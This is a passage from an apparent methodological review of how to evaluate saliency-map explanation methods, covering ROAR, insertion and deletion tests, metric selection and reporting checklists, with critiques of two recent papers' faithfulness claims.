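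A purpose such as "debugging" is too vague to determine which metric to use. An engineer debugging the zebra classifier might want to know which feature is enough for the label or which feature the classifier can't do without, and the ranking of the two maps reverses between these questions. The purpose has to be as specific as a claim that a test could refute.

The best argument for reporting many properties side by side is that the inventor of a general method can't foresee every use. Reviews by Nauta and colleagues and by Dembinsky and colleagues both treat explanation quality as several separate properties. Sarpong and Commey recommend using at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability, and suggest Quantus, a software toolkit that calculates many such metrics. Reporting several metrics lets readers see when a method wins on only one.

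A long table of scores can also mislead readers. Max-sensitivity, which *XAI-Units* gives as an example of a robustness metric, measures the largest change in a map when the input changes slightly, so a method that always returns the same blank map gets a perfect score. Listing this score beside a faithfulness score makes the two look equally important, and authors can emphasise whichever rows favour their method.

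Gevaert and colleagues suggest shortening the table by running every metric on a small pilot set, discarding those with low alpha, and keeping only one from each group of strongly correlated metrics. In their ImageNet example, they used 64 images and a cut-off of 0.3. Grad-CAM then beat DeepSHAP on most of the remaining metrics but did much worse on two. The procedure saves computation, but it selects metrics for their consistency, so a metric that consistently gives smooth maps high scores would pass.

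Judging maps by success in a practical task does not require a correct map. User studies do this, and Sarpong and Commey describe a version that needs no participants in the final test. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez trained networks with a penalty on the gradient at features that people had marked as irrelevant. If such a network stops using a known false clue, the gradient was useful for that repair, but that is weak evidence that the same maps would help to find a clue nobody had marked.

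Starting from a specific claim seems the best of these approaches, mainly because it rules out unsuitable tests before anyone sees the results. Reporting several metrics is still worthwhile if each is relevant to the claim.

### Matching the test to the claim

| Claim | Suitable test | Unsuitable test | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **This model relies on *x*** | Alter *x* and record the original model's output | ROAR; boxes around objects | An equally large change elsewhere; several replacement values; altering *x* together with its likely substitutes |
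| ***x* helps to predict the label** | Train new models with and without *x* | A fixed-model test; randomising the weights | Several types of model; repeated training; masks that can't reveal the class |
| **Users understand the model better with these maps** | Have people predict the model's output for new inputs | Ratings; trust in the model | A group without maps; examples that the model gets wrong |
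| **This method can reveal a shortcut** | Plant a shortcut and confirm that the model uses it | Scores on ordinary photographs | A model that ignores the shortcut; users who don't know what to look for |
| **The maps depend on what the model learned** | Randomise the weights, as a pass-or-fail test | Ranking methods by how much their maps change | More than one measure of similarity |

An engineer who suspects that a boat classifier relies on water should use the test in the top row. They could replace the water in a few hundred photographs and count how many labels change, then do the same with an equally large patch of sky. If both replacements change the same number of labels, the classifier may be reacting to the editing. If neither changes any labels, the engineer should also try removing the water and the harbour together, since either could be enough for the label.

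A biologist looking for regions of a scan that show signs of disease needs the test in the second row, and a company that must explain decisions to customers needs the test in the third.

### ROAR scores in 2026

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows, so that the broad structure of a photograph appears before the fine detail. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, the method had the lowest accuracy curve of those compared. New networks trained with half the pixels deleted reached about 30 percent accuracy. The paper concludes that the method finds the features "essential for the model's decision-making process".

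But the drop in accuracy was measured in the new networks, not in the model whose decisions the maps explain. The result supports only the narrower claim that deleting the pixels this method ranks highest left new networks with less usable information about the label than deleting the pixels the other methods rank highest. This doesn't show that the ranking is better, because the method aims for cleaner, less scattered maps, and compact masks can lower accuracy wherever they fall. Controlling for mask shape would help separate its effect from that of the ranking.

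The same paper has more relevant evidence for its claim about the model, from insertion and deletion tests on the original networks. The new method had the highest insertion score minus deletion score in seven of nine combinations of dataset and network. This supports the claim that the original networks' outputs respond strongly to the pixels the method ranks highest, subject to the usual doubts about unfamiliar inputs. The paper combines these results with ROAR, ROAD and overlap with boxes around objects into what it calls a "triangulated" case for faithfulness. But triangulation requires several measurements of the same thing, and a box records where the object is, regardless of what the network used.

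*AGOP-IxG* applies ROAR to two datasets of personal records, and interprets a small area under the accuracy curve as a "more faithful global feature ranking". Its procedure avoids two of ROAR's problems with photographs. It averages the size of each feature's score over the training records, so the signs of the scores can't affect the order. It then replaces the same top-ranked columns in every record, so the mask can't reveal the class. This makes it a fairly clean test of data relevance. It can show, for example, how much accuracy a new network of this type loses without these columns, but it isn't evidence that the ranking is faithful to the original network.

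Accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. On the credit-card dataset, the original network was 77.4 percent accurate at predicting whether clients would default. Always answering "no default" would have been slightly more accurate, because about 78 percent of the clients didn't default. A fall from that accuracy is weak evidence of how much information the deleted columns carried. *AGOP-IxG* sensibly concludes that none of its five methods leads by a meaningful margin on either dataset.

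The paper's own method led on most measures on artificial data with known answers, but came last on the other dataset, which concerns income. The paper's explanation is that ROAR tests one ranking for the whole dataset, while the method aims to explain individual predictions. The artificial results may also call for caution, because the known answers came from the formula that generated the labels, not from the trained network. On the two harder artificial tasks, the network had memorised even the noisy labels in its training data, so it may well have used features that the formula ignores. A method that filters out those features would match the formula better but the network worse.

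Sarpong and Commey call ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it controls for distribution shift. ROAR does this by training new networks, so it would be safer to call it one of the more defensible tests of how much information about the label a ranking captures. Their reporting checklist has entries for the model and the output being explained. For ROAR, it would also need an entry for the retrained networks, because the score depends on them as well as on the network that produced the maps.

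### What to state with a ROAR score

Sarpong and Commey's checklist already covers how the map was made, including the baseline, the meaning of a missing feature, any smoothing and the random seeds. A ROAR report should add the following:

- The target. For ROAR this is normally data relevance, and the conclusion should mention the new networks and the dataset instead of "the model's reasoning".
- The replacement value, and how accurately a network can predict the class from the masks alone. High accuracy on this check is a warning of possible mask leakage.
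- The treatment of signs. The authors should say whether they ranked pixels by signed, absolute or squared scores, and compare the methods under the same rule.
- The label that each map explains, whether the correct one or the one the original network predicted.
- Results for a random block covering the same area, as well as for scattered random pixels.
- Results for a blurred copy of each map, to show how much smoothing alone changes the score.
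- The variation between training runs, and what varied. Retraining five times on maps from one original network shows how stable the accuracies are. It doesn't show whether maps from another original network would give the same ranking.

The controls add more training to a test that already requires a lot of it. With five removal levels and five training runs at each, the random block requires 25 extra networks, which every method in the comparison can share. A blurred copy requires another 25 for each method. Someone without enough compute could run the controls at a single removal level, which would take five networks for the block and five for each blurred map. That would be enough to reveal a large effect of mask shape at that level, but not to rank two methods with similar scores.
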